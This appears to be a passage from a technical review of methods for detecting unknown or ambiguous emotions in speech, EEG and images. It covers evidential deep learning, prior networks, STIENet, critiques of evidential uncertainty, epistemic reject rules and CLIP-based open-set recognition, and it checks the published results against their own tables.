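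Schrüfer and colleagues tested entropy and Monte Carlo dropout on an ordinary classifier, and trained other classifiers with two methods designed to quantify uncertainty. The classifiers build on wav2vec 2.0, a network pretrained on large amounts of speech.

Evidential deep learning replaces probabilities with amounts of evidence. The network gives each of $K$ emotions a non-negative amount $e_k$, and the uncertainty is

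$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1)}$$

With four emotions and no evidence for any of them, $u$ is 1. A softmax cannot represent this absence of evidence. With 12 units of evidence for happiness and none for the other three emotions, $u$ is 4/16, or 0.25.

A prior network is similar, but it is also trained to respond to unfamiliar inputs. Its four outputs set the shape of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. For a happy clip, the training target might be (101, 1, 1, 1), which puts almost all the weight on happiness. For an input outside the known classes, the target is (1, 1, 1, 1), which makes every combination of probabilities equally plausible. Schrüfer and colleagues trained one prior network on speech alone and another with recordings of background noise as the unfamiliar inputs.

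These are the mean uncertainties on EmoDB:

| Method | Known emotions | Unseen emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.333 | 0.850 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.256 | 0.387 |
| Prior network, speech only | 0.239 | 0.725 |
| Prior network, speech and noise | 0.374 | 0.813 |

Every method was more uncertain about the unseen emotions on average. That is encouraging, since softmax scores were often no better than chance for unseen facial expressions. But an average doesn't show how much the scores for known and unseen emotions overlap. A method with an average of 0.850 could be moderately uncertain about every unseen clip, or very uncertain about some and confident in its labels for the rest. The paper reports no AUROC or error rate at a threshold, so a developer can't tell how many bored voices the system would label as a known emotion instead of abstaining.

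The average entropy also isn't very high, given that entropy over four emotions can reach 1.39 with natural logarithms. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03 have an entropy of about 0.86, so for a typical unseen clip, one known emotion may still be much more probable than the others.

The methods ranked differently on inputs without speech. The prior network trained with background noise clearly separated speech from music, noise and near silence, although its training included only one of the noise collections. Evidential deep learning separated them slightly, and the other methods showed no visible separation. But this prior network's gap between known and unseen emotions was no larger than that of plain entropy. Training on noise taught it to recognize recordings without usable speech, which a separate speech detector could also do.

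In Schrüfer and colleagues' test, entropy from an ordinary classifier did not visibly separate speech from non-speech, so a system that relies on it would still need a speech detector. This casts doubt on their suggestion that simple entropy reduces the need for such extra filters.

As white noise increasingly masked the voice, the ordinary classifier made more mistakes, but entropy and dropout showed less uncertainty about its wrong labels. With evidential deep learning, uncertainty rose for all labels, and faster than accuracy fell. The prior networks did best because their uncertainty about correct labels rose steadily, which is appropriate when more of those labels are correct by chance.

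The choice of unseen emotions also affects how comparable these studies are. Schrüfer and colleagues treat boredom as unseen, while Gao and colleagues treat it as a form of neutral and surprise as a form of happiness. A system that labels a bored voice "neutral" would therefore be wrong in the first study and right in the second.

### Placing a voice in an emotion space

A developer could also place emotions along three dimensions that psychologists often use: valence, arousal and dominance, which is how much control a person seems to have. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, but fear is low in dominance and anger is high. Boredom would be mildly unpleasant and low in arousal. A system that estimated these values could detect a group of clips far from all the emotions it had learned, and their position would partly show what they have in common.

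*E-ODN* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses this general idea. Its Emotion Open Deep Network maps each speech clip's features into a three-dimensional emotional space, infers emotions that were not among its classes, and creates starting weights for new ones. Besides rejecting unknown emotions, the network can then add an emotion and keep learning, as in the later steps of the cycle that Zhu and colleagues describe.

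Ma and colleagues report that the network outperforms earlier models on data with many unevenly represented emotions and makes finer distinctions. Better accuracy on such data is useful, but it does not show that the network can detect an emotion absent from training. To test this, researchers could withhold one emotion from training, then measure how often the network creates a new class for it and how often it creates one for an emotion it was trained on.

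Corpus shift could also cause errors in this approach. Loud, fast speech tends to sound highly aroused, so moving the microphone could change the recorded volume and shift a voice's position in the space. If a whole corpus fell in an empty region, the network might treat its recording conditions as a new emotion.

Other systems rely on descriptions of the unseen emotion. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emotion Recognition in Speech Using Semantic-Embedding Prototypes*, Xu, Deng and colleagues represent unseen emotions by the meanings of their names. *Audio System One Model* (2026) takes its labels as text and can answer yes-or-no questions about emotions outside its training labels. Its AUROC was 0.714 for eight such emotions, measured against listeners' secondary votes, and 0.762 for the emotions it had trained on. The small difference is promising, but someone still has to name the emotion to test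 for.

### Training an "unknown" output across corpora

*Cross-corpus open-set Speech Emotion Recognition Method Based on Spatiotemporal Features* (Zhou and Luo, Interspeech 2025) presents STIENet, which addresses unseen emotions and corpus shift together. STIENet trains on labelled clips from a source corpus and unlabelled clips from a target corpus, which contains all the source's emotions and some unknown ones.

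A convolutional network picks out short patterns in the sound, and a second network combines them over time, reading the clip both forwards and backwards. The classifier at the end has an output for each of the $K$ known emotions and one more for "unknown". Five losses train the system:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{cls}} + \beta L_{\text{rej}} + \gamma L_{\text{MMD}} + \delta L_{\text{MMD-class}} + \varepsilon L_{\text{inv}}$$

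$L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on the source's labelled clips. $L_{\text{MMD}}$ reduces corpus shift by bringing the average features of the two corpora together:

$$L_{\text{MMD}} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i^s) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi(x_j^t)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $x_i^s$ and $x_j^t$ are source and target clips, and $\phi$ gives their features. The target's average includes its unknown emotions, so matching it to the source's average can misalign the known ones. For example, suppose that one feature measures arousal, that known emotions average 0.9 in both corpora, and that unknown ones average 0.3. If half of the target clips are unknown, the target's average is 0.6. Shifting the target up by 0.3 to match the source moves its known emotions to 1.2 and its unknown ones to 0.6. Both groups are then 0.3 away from the source's known emotions, although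 the target's known emotions matched them exactly before the shift.

$L_{\text{MMD-class}}$ should reduce this problem by matching the averages of each emotion separately. But the target data has no labels, so the system has to use its own predictions. If it predicts that bored clips are happy, this loss pulls them towards the average for happy speech.

$L_{\text{rej}}$ trains the "unknown" output. Zhou and Luo simulate unknown clips by randomly switching off some features of source clips, then apply cross-entropy with "unknown" as the right answer:

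$$L_{\text{rej}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{unknown} \mid \tilde{x})\right]$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is a simulated unknown. A happy clip with some features missing is still a happy clip, though, and may resemble a poor recording more than a new emotion. $L_{\text{cls}}$ also trains the system to call the undamaged version happy, so the two losses pull in opposite directions unless the damage is easy to recognize.

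The last loss keeps the system from rejecting too much:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{L_{\text{rej}} + \eta}$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. As the system gets better at calling simulated unknowns "unknown", $L_{\text{rej}}$ shrinks and $L_{\text{inv}}$ grows. Setting the derivative of $\beta L_{\text{rej}} + \varepsilon L_{\text{inv}}$ to zero shows where the two balance:

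$$L_{\text{rej}} + \eta = \sqrt{\varepsilon / \beta}$$

Zhou and Luo recommend a $\beta$ from 1.0 to 1.5 and an $\varepsilon$ from 1.5 to 2.0, which puts the balance at a rejection loss between about 1.0 and 1.4. That corresponds to a typical probability of 0.37 to 0.24 for "unknown". With three known emotions and one unknown output, an even spread would give 0.25. These two losses therefore discourage the system from becoming confident even about its simulated unknowns. The other losses also affect the result, so this calculation suggests weak rejection but can't predict the system's behaviour.

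### What the twelve corpus pairs show

Zhou and Luo used four corpora: EmoDB (which they call Berlin), SAVEE, the English eNTERFACE with 1,257 clips and the Chinese CASIA with 900. They used each corpus as the source with each of the others as the target, which gives 12 pairs. Anger, fear and happiness are the known emotions, and the target's other emotions are unknown. All the test clips come from the target, so a model can't separate known from unknown emotions by recognizing the corpus.

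The next table gives OS and OS\* for each pair, with the best OS among the six other methods compared. The last two columns give rough calculations, which are explained below, of the share of unknown clips that STIENet rejected.

| Source → target | OS | OS\* | Best other OS | Rejected, if each emotion counts equally | Rejected, if "unknown" is one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoDB → CASIA | 46.33 | 60.56 | 30.40 | 32% | 4% |
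| EmoDB → eNTERFACE | 45.66 | 62.09 | 32.83 | 29% | Below 0 |
| EmoDB → SAVEE | 49.17 | 65.56 | 41.25 | 37% | 0% |
| CASIA → EmoDB | 60.36 | 80.48 | 54.18 | 45% | 0% |
| CASIA → eNTERFACE | 38.39 | 51.18 | 37.00 | 26% | 0% |
| CASIA → SAVEE | 48.83 | 63.78 | 50.83 | 38% | 4% |
| eNTERFACE → EmoDB | 56.82 | 75.76 | 61.21 | 43% | 0% |
| eNTERFACE → CASIA | 40.33 | 53.75 | 49.06 | 27% | 0% |
| eNTERFACE → SAVEE | 42.80 | 56.11 | 57.09 | 33% | 3% |
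| SAVEE → EmoDB | 58.00 | 74.18 | 49.25 | 46% | 9% |
| SAVEE → CASIA | 42.21 | 56.28 | 55.00 | 28% | 0% |
| SAVEE → eNTERFACE | 40.52 | 54.03 | 53.18 | 27% | 0% |

Zhou and Luo write that STIENet is best on all 12 pairs, with averages of 47.61 for OS and 68.33 for OS\*. Their tables give averages of about 47.5 and 62.8. On six pairs, at least one other method has a higher OS than STIENet, and on one pair, a higher OS\*. They also write that the gap between the two measures is smaller for STIENet (20.72 points) than for its closest relative, DAOD (28.17 points), but the tables show the reverse, with gaps of about 15.4 for STIENet and 5.8 for DAOD.

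The scores are also the best of ten runs with different random starting points. A developer with an unlabelled target corpus couldn't tell which run was best, so an average over the runs would be more informative.

OS combines known and unknown clips, so a little algebra can recover the share of unknown clips rejected, $u$. CASIA has three known and three unknown emotions. If each counts equally, OS is the average of OS\* and $u$, and for EmoDB to CASIA

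$$u = 2 \times 46.33 - 60.56 \approx 32\%$$

EmoDB has four unknown emotions, which make up 4/7 of the total, and the same reasoning gives 45% for CASIA to EmoDB. On this reading, STIENet labelled more than half of the unknown clips as anger, fear or happiness on every pair. Rejecting every clip would have given a higher OS on ten of the 12 pairs.

The usual definition of OS counts all unknown emotions as one class. OS would then be three quarters of OS\* plus a quarter of $u$, and the estimates fall to about 4% and 0%. This reading fits the numbers better. On seven of the 12 pairs, OS is three quarters of OS\* to within 0.02 points, which is what a system would score if it rejected no unknown clips at all. That would be a remarkable coincidence under the first reading. (For EmoDB to eNTERFACE, OS is slightly too low even for zero rejection, perhaps because the two figures come from different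 runs.)

Some of the comparison methods' scores don't fit the usual definition of OS. On SAVEE to CASIA, TNMF has an OS\* of 9.01 and an OS of 55.00. If "unknown" were one class of four, its OS could be at most 31.8. If every emotion were counted equally, the figures would fit a method that rejects nearly everything. The tables may therefore mix two versions of OS, and if they do, the OS comparisons mean little. STIENet's higher OS\* on 11 pairs is better evidence that it recognizes known emotions across corpora, but OS\* doesn't measure rejection.

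### Brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, has a problem similar to corpus shift. Signals differ between people and sessions, partly because electrode positions vary slightly. Researchers also often evoke emotions with film clips. If they hold out fear from training, they may also hold out all the frightening films, and a detector could respond to the unfamiliar films rather than to the unfamiliar emotion. A good test would therefore use several films for each emotion and take known and unknown emotions from the same people and sessions.

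*A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) compares open-set methods on EEG, with types of epileptic seizure as the classes. According to the paper, researchers have evaluated these methods mainly on images. Seizures differ greatly from emotions in EEG, so a score's success at rejecting an unfamiliar seizure type would be weak evidence that it could reject an unfamiliar emotion.

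## Telling an ambiguous emotion from an unfamiliar one

A speech classifier can be unsure about a clip because the clip is ambiguous or because it is unlike anything in the training data. If ten listeners split evenly between sadness and neutral, more training clips won't settle which label is right. A bored voice may be clear to a listener, but a classifier that never trained on boredom has no examples to compare it with.

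Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited training data. Franc and Paplham (2025) explain in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric. For an unknown emotion, it also matters which data the developer adds, because a million more clips of sadness and neutral would give the classifier no information about boredom.

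An ambiguous emotion and an unfamiliar one require different outputs, but either could produce a top softmax probability of 0.5, so the system needs a second number to tell them apart.

### Counting evidence

Evidential deep learning, which Schrüfer and colleagues tried on unseen emotions in speech, is meant to supply that number. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace the softmax with a function that can't go below zero and treat its outputs as evidence. Adding 1 to the evidence $e_k$ for each of the $K$ classes gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution:

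$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k, \qquad \hat{p}_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

Here $S$ is the total strength, $\hat{p}_k$ is the expected probability of class $k$, and $u$ is the uncertainty. Each class also has a belief of $e_k/S$, and the beliefs and $u$ add up to one. With four emotions, three invented clips might give these results:

| Evidence | Dirichlet parameters | Total strength | Top probability | $u$ |
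|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 0, 0, 0) | (21, 1, 1, 1) | 24 | 0.875 | 0.167 |
| (10, 10, 0, 0) | (11, 11, 1, 1) | 24 | 0.458 | 0.167 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

The clip with evidence for two emotions has the same $u$ as the clip with evidence for one, because $u$ measures how much evidence is missing overall, regardless of whether it conflicts. The top probability falls when the evidence conflicts, so the two numbers together could separate all three clips. A system could reject a clip when $u$ is above 0.5, and name two emotions when both $u$ and the top probability are low.

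### How training treats conflicting evidence

This only works if the network really produces evidence like (10, 10, 0, 0) for an ambiguous clip, and that depends on the training loss. Wu and colleagues, who applied the method to disputed speech, use the following loss for a clip with label $y$:

$$L = \log S - \log \alpha_y + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde{\alpha})\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

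The first two terms equal $-\log \hat{p}_y$, so minimising them raises the probability of the right label. The last term penalises evidence for wrong labels. In $\tilde{\alpha}$, the parameter for the right label is reset to 1, and the KL divergence measures how far the remaining evidence is from zero. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

Sensoy and colleagues had tried the same first part and found that it produced too much evidence and less stable results. They preferred a squared error:

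$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k - \hat{p}_k)^2 + \frac{\hat{p}_k(1-\hat{p}_k)}{S+1}\right]$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. They kept the penalty, because they wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for any input the network can't classify correctly.

That aim causes a problem with ambiguous inputs. If many training clips sound alike but half are labelled sadness and half neutral, the network has to give them all the same evidence, and each clip's evidence for the other label counts as wrong. With four emotions and a $\lambda$ of 0.8, Wu and colleagues' loss is lowest when each of the two emotions gets about 0.5 units of evidence, which makes $u$ about 0.8. With a $\lambda$ of 0.2, each gets about 2 units and $u$ is about 0.5. If a type of clip always has the same label, the loss doesn't penalize its evidence, so its $u$ can fall towards zero.

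Training can therefore turn conflict into missing evidence. The clip with evidence (10, 10, 0, 0) shows what $u$ would mean if the network kept the two apart, but the penalty discourages the network from doing so. The result also depends on $\lambda$, which the developer chooses. (Wu and colleagues used 0.8 for IEMOCAP and 0.2 for CREMA-D, and they observed that larger values gave higher uncertainty.)

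### Detecting disputed speech

Wu and colleagues tested three ways of handling clips on which listeners' votes tied. All their systems use the same pretrained speech network, with about 300 million frozen parameters and a small trainable classifier on top.

Wu and colleagues first added "disputed" as an extra class and trained on some of the tied clips. Accuracy on clips with a majority label fell from 0.582 to 0.447 on IEMOCAP and from 0.714 to 0.568 on CREMA-D. The extra class also detected new disputed clips poorly, with an AUROC of 0.461 on IEMOCAP and 0.552 on CREMA-D. On IEMOCAP, the classifier put only about a tenth of them in the new class and about half in "others", which is mostly frustration. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the class mixing many emotions. A tie between anger and frustration probably doesn't sound much like a tie between happiness and neutral.

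They then trained only on clips with a majority label and treated the disputed clips as out-of-distribution inputs, to be detected by high uncertainty. They compared evidential deep learning with an ordinary softmax classifier, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of ten networks:

| Method | AUROC, IEMOCAP | AUROC, CREMA-D | Accuracy, IEMOCAP | Accuracy, CREMA-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.550 | 0.578 | 0.582 | 0.714 |
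| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.566 | 0.619 | 0.584 | 0.717 |
| Ensemble | 0.567 | 0.598 | 0.593 | 0.731 |
| Evidential | 0.610 | 0.645 | 0.611 | 0.711 |

The evidential classifier detected disputed clips best on both corpora without a clear loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues call the detection effective, but an AUROC of 0.610 means that a random disputed clip gets a higher uncertainty score than a random agreed one only 61% of the time. With 16% of the IEMOCAP test clips disputed, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.227. This is roughly the share of flagged clips that are disputed, averaged over thresholds, so about three out of four flagged clips would have a majority label. On CREMA-D, the area was 0.234, with 9.7% of clips disputed.

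The lead over the best alternative is also small, at 0.043 on IEMOCAP and 0.026 on CREMA-D. The comparison changes both the classifier and the score, since it uses $u$ for the evidential classifier and the top probability for the others. Scoring the evidential classifier by its top probability as well would show how much $u$ contributes. That probability might even do better than $u$, because it falls when evidence conflicts.

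The weak results are partly due to how the test defines "disputed". Most IEMOCAP clips have three votes, which can't split evenly between two labels. A clip halfway between sadness and neutral therefore always gets a majority label and counts as agreed, unless someone hears a third emotion. If ten listeners each chose between the two labels by coin toss, the vote would still tie only about 25% of the time. Even a perfect measure of ambiguity would therefore fall well short of an AUROC of 1 on such a test.

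Treating these clips as out-of-distribution is also a problem because they come from the same speakers, rooms and recording sessions as the training clips, and their emotions are usually on the list. A score that measured only unfamiliarity should be close to chance here. $u$ does somewhat better, which suggests that it responds to conflict, as expected from the penalty. But evidential uncertainty also rose for Schrüfer and colleagues' unseen emotions, so a high $u$ doesn't show whether a clip is ambiguous or unfamiliar.

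A developer who only wants fewer wrong labels can abstain when $u$ is high without knowing why it is high. Wu and colleagues' classifier was more accurate on clips with low $u$. Its confidence also matched its accuracy better than the alternatives' did, with an average gap of 0.103 on IEMOCAP, against 0.206 for softmax.

### Predicting how people would vote

In their third approach, Wu and colleagues stop trying to reject disputed clips. They explain why with three examples. One clip gets eight votes for anger and one for frustration, another gets five and four, and a third gets five and five. Majority voting gives the first two the same label and leaves the third without one, although the second clip's votes are much closer to the third's than to the first's. A detector that rejects disputed clips has to separate two clips that differ by one vote. It also discards the useful information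 that listeners heard anger and frustration rather than, say, happiness.

Their system instead predicts how the votes would be distributed over the emotions. If $n_k$ is the number of votes for emotion $k$, the main part of the loss becomes

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\,(\log S - \log \alpha_k)$$

The next table gives the negative log-likelihood of people's votes on the disputed clips, which is lower when the predicted distribution fits them better:

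| Method | IEMOCAP | CREMA-D |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, majority labels | 1.924 | 2.054 |
| Evidential, majority labels | 1.019 | 1.021 |
| Softmax, vote shares | 1.137 | 0.774 |
| Evidential, all votes | 0.953 | 0.698 |

The evidential system trained on all the votes fits best on both corpora, even though its training data included only clips with a majority label. It labels agreed clips about as accurately as the other systems or better (0.624 on IEMOCAP and 0.718 on CREMA-D). On CREMA-D, most of the improvement comes from using the votes, since an ordinary softmax trained on vote shares reaches 0.774. The evidential loss matters more on IEMOCAP.

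For one IEMOCAP clip with two votes for anger and two for frustration, the classifiers trained on majority labels strongly favored frustration, while the evidential systems trained on votes predicted the tie. Predicting the tie is more useful than abstaining to someone deciding whether to look at the recording.

This system's uncertainty estimate is less well founded than its predicted distribution. The preprint derives the loss by averaging the probability of the votes over the Dirichlet distribution, but its formula for that average is wrong when there is more than one vote. With two emotions and one vote for each, the probability of the votes should be 0.33 for parameters of (1, 1) and 0.48 for (10, 10), but the preprint's formula gives 0.5 for both. With the correct formula, the loss would depend partly on total evidence. The published formula depends only on the proportions between the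 parameters, and so does the penalty in the version shown in the table. The loss in that version therefore constrains $u$ only through the minimum of 1 for each parameter.

Still, Wu and colleagues found that the predictions got worse as $u$ rose, and on disputed clips this was true only of the evidential systems trained on votes. So $u$ has some practical value here, even if the loss doesn't explain why.

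Like the vote shares in FERPlus, the predictions cover only the listed emotions, so the system will divide its prediction for a bored voice among them even though boredom isn't listed. The system also needs every annotator's vote, which many datasets don't provide.

Researchers have since extended the approach to other data. *EM2LDL* (2025) introduces a multilingual corpus of mixed emotions, including clips in which the speaker switches language, and labels each clip with a distribution over emotions. According to the paper, most earlier work of this kind used a single language and controlled laboratory recordings. *Emotion as a Distribution* (2026) predicts probabilities over valence and arousal instead of named emotions, and *AmbER$^2$* (2026) addresses ambiguous emotion in speech and text together. A distribution over valence and arousal can describe a bored voice, but it doesn't indicate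 whether the training data contained anything similar.

### Whether evidential uncertainty measures inexperience

If $u$ reliably measured what a model lacks experience of, a developer could combine it with a predicted vote distribution and handle both cases. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, argue that it doesn't. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training data grow. They prove that for several common versions of the loss, the network's best strategy is to aim for a fixed target:

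$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{\eta_k(x)}{\lambda}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{K}{K + 1/\lambda}$$

where $\eta_k(x)$ is the true share of label $k$ for inputs like $x$. The number of training examples appears nowhere in the formula. With four emotions and a $\lambda$ of 0.05, a clear clip gets parameters of (21, 1, 1, 1) and an evenly disputed one gets (11, 11, 1, 1). Both have a $u$ of 0.167, whether the network trained on a thousand clips or a million. If the developer changes $\lambda$ to 0.01, $u$ falls to 0.038 for both, although nobody has learned anything new about the clips.

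The experimental results match the proof. When Shen and colleagues trained image classifiers on larger and larger samples, accuracy rose but the measured epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

The proof assumes that the penalty applies to all the evidence. Wu and colleagues' penalty exempts the evidence for the right label, so their $u$ can differ between clear and disputed clips. But their $u$ has the same basic defect, since changing $\lambda$ from 0.8 to 0.2 in the calculation above lowered it from about 0.8 to 0.5 for an evenly disputed clip.

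Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose comparing a classifier's uncertainty about an input with how much its predictions would vary if it were retrained many times, each time on newly collected data. This spread shows how much the predictions depend on the particular training sample. They measured it in a simulation with two classes, using 100 rounds of fresh data and retraining. The evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from the spread, especially where there were no training data.

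They also show that losses like the first part of Wu and colleagues' have no unique solution. Doubling every $\alpha_k$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss can't determine their total. In the simulation, training repeatedly on the same data with such a loss produced very different amounts of evidence. A penalty reduced the variation, but it did so by imposing what Jürgens and colleagues call an uncertainty budget, whose size depends on $\lambda$.

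Both papers accept that evidential methods can rank inputs well. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the methods' resemblance to the energy score. If the network computes each parameter as $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$ from a logit $z_k$, then $\log S$ is exactly the energy score, and $u$ ranks inputs in the same order. Wu and colleagues' network computes evidence differently, but its total strength plays a similar role. The critique therefore does not affect their AUROCs, which depend only on the ranking. But it does mean that a $u$ of 0.8 has no fixed meaning, and a threshold chosen for one system or corpus may not suit another.

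### Replies and repairs

The closest thing to a defence is Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. They interpret $u$ as distributional uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the class probabilities for a given input once the network's weights are fixed. A standard measure of this is the mutual information between the label and the class probabilities. They show that for a large total strength it is approximately

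$$I \approx \frac{K-1}{2S}$$

so it rises and falls with $u$. But they concede that it doesn't vanish with unlimited data. The result shows that $u$ is a sensible summary of the Dirichlet distribution the network outputs. It doesn't show that the network outputs the right one, which was the critics' point.

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, accept the critique and change the method. They train an ordinary classifier for the probabilities $p_k(x)$ and a separate model for the density $d(x)$, which is high where training examples are common. With $n$ training examples, the parameters become

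$$\alpha_k = 1 + n\,d(x)\,p_k(x)$$

The evidence for each label is now roughly the number of similar training examples with that label. A disputed clip that resembles 20 training clips, half labelled sadness and half neutral, has evidence (10, 10, 0, 0) and a $u$ of 0.167. A clip that resembles none has a $u$ of 1. The worked example with four emotions then gives the intended result, and more data reduces $u$.

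Carlotti and colleagues report better calibration under changed conditions. In emotion recognition, though, density could be low for a known emotion in a new corpus and high for contemptuous faces that resemble neutral ones. Density is also hard to estimate when there are many features, and Shen and colleagues found that earlier density-based methods could fail even with a moderate number.

Other repairs change the loss or the distribution. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the Dirichlet with a more flexible distribution and reports that this reduces the problems in practice. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) addresses a different fault, that standard evidential networks can assign a lot of evidence to random noise. This is consistent with Schrüfer and colleagues' test, where the evidential method separated speech from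 noise poorly.

To address this, Shen and colleagues use several networks again. They train each on a different random subset of the data, then train a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The final network learns to give low uncertainty where those predictions agree. This method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and wrong labels, and its uncertainty did fall as the data grew. However, training takes more computation, and the networks can still all give an unknown emotion the same wrong label.

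### Rejecting only for lack of experience

Chow's rule abstains whenever the chance of error is too high, for any reason. Franc and Paplham propose a rule that ignores ambiguity and abstains only when the training data are insufficient. They divide the total uncertainty $T$ into an aleatoric part $A$ and an epistemic part $E$:

$$T(x) = A(x) + E(x), \qquad \text{reject if } E(x) > \delta$$

$E$ is the expected regret, meaning how much worse the learned predictor is likely to do than the best possible one. The threshold $\delta$ is the cost of abstaining. If a wrong label costs 1 and a right one costs nothing, the regret is

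$$E(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\max_k p(k \mid x, \theta)\right] - \max_k \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[p(k \mid x, \theta)\right]$$

where the average is over the models $\theta$ that are plausible given the training data. Suppose there are two such models, equally plausible. For one clip, both give sadness and neutral 0.5 each. For another, one model gives sadness 0.9 and neutral 0.1, and the other gives the reverse. The average is 0.5 for both clips, so $T$ is 0.5 and Chow's rule treats them alike. But $E$ is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ for the disputed clip and $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ for the other one. With a $\delta$ of 0.3, the system answers only the disputed clip.

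That result is odd if the system must give a single label, because it will be wrong about half the time. A clinician may care about those errors even though no other system could do better. The rule makes more sense when the answer is a distribution or a set of labels. The system can then report that listeners would be split between sadness and neutral, and it abstains only when it can't predict the split. For a predicted distribution, Franc and Paplham derive a regret equal to the average KL divergence between each plausible model's distribution and the average distribution across those models.

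The rule has so far been tested only on simulated data, where the task was to predict a number from a noisy cubic curve. Across 3,000 trials at each sample size, it had the lowest regret for a given coverage. With few training examples, it was nearly identical to a rule based on total uncertainty, because most of the uncertainty was epistemic. Its advantage over that rule appeared as the data grew. The setting favoured the rule, because the predictor was given the form of the curve and the amount of noise, and the test measured the same regret that the rule is designed to minimise.

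An unknown emotion violates a more basic assumption, that the correct answer is on the list. The regret compares the system with the best predictor among the models under consideration, all of which choose from the listed emotions. If boredom is not listed and both models give a bored voice a 0.9 probability of sadness, the regret is zero and the system answers "sadness". The rule can detect a lack of training data for the known emotions, but it detects an unlisted emotion only if that emotion makes the models disagree.

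Wu and colleagues tested disputed clips, and Schrüfer and colleagues tested unseen emotions, but neither tested both. Researchers could do so with CREMA-D by withholding disgust from training and then comparing three groups of clips: clear examples of the other five emotions, clips on which listeners were split between two of those five, and clips that most listeners heard as disgust. A useful pair of scores would indicate conflict for the split clips and inexperience for the disgust clips.

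## Using pretrained image, text and audio models to detect unknown emotions

The speech classifiers in the last two sections build on networks pretrained on large amounts of speech, which taught them about sound but not the names of emotions. CLIP was trained on pictures and their captions. Some of those captions probably describe people as contemptuous, bored or embarrassed, so CLIP's features may help separate contempt from happiness even if the developer has no pictures labelled contempt. PromptEmo, which handled a change of dataset best in the tests on faces, adapts CLIP. But if CLIP's training data included contemptuous faces, it is less clear what a test with contempt as the "unknown" emotion measures.

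### Matching a picture with a sentence

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the encoders together so that an image's embedding points in a similar direction to its own caption's embedding and away from the embeddings of other captions. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are in direction. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

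To classify a picture, a developer writes one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" in OpenAI's *CLIP*. If $v$ is the picture's embedding and $t_k$ the embedding of the phrase for class $k$, the probabilities are

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\gamma \cos(v,\, t_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma \cos(v,\, t_j)}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling factor of about 100. Suppose a contemptuous face has a similarity of 0.26 to the phrase for happiness, 0.25 to the one for neutral and 0.22 to the one for sadness. The probabilities are then 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the system returns "happiness". It is still a closed-set classifier, whatever CLIP's training data included.

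Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested CLIP on 50,000 photographs of everyday objects from 1,000 classes. They ran each photograph twice, once with every class on the list of possible labels and once with the correct class removed. The AUROC of the softmax score was 0.797. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct labels, only 46% of the accepted labels were correct, which works out to accepting about 69% of the photographs whose class was missing. CLIP had almost certainly trained on pictures of most of these objects, so training on a class doesn't ensure that a model will reject a photograph of that class when its label is missing.

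A longer list isn't an easy fix either. When Miller and colleagues added related classes, both labelling and rejection got worse.

Developers can also adapt CLIP to a task without retraining its encoders. A method called CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" in the prompt with vectors that the text encoder processes like words. Training adjusts only these vectors, known as learnable prompts, to make the known classes easier to tell apart. This needs far less data than retraining the encoders and preserves what they learned from the web.

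### A reference point for "not this emotion"

A similarity of 0.26 to "happy" could be high for one picture and low for another. A negative prompt, such as "not happy", provides a second score to compare it with. If the same face has a similarity of 0.28 to "not happy", that is a reason to doubt the label "happy". If every known emotion scores lower than its negative prompt, that is a reason to reject the face.

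The simplest negatives are random strings. Miller and colleagues added 2,500 of them, such as "braxl", to the list of classes and rejected any picture that matched one of them best. This reduced the number of accepted pictures whose class was not on the list from 50,000 to 35,092, but accuracy on the listed classes fell from 62.1% to 57.3%. With some models, the strings mainly matched pictures that already had low scores.

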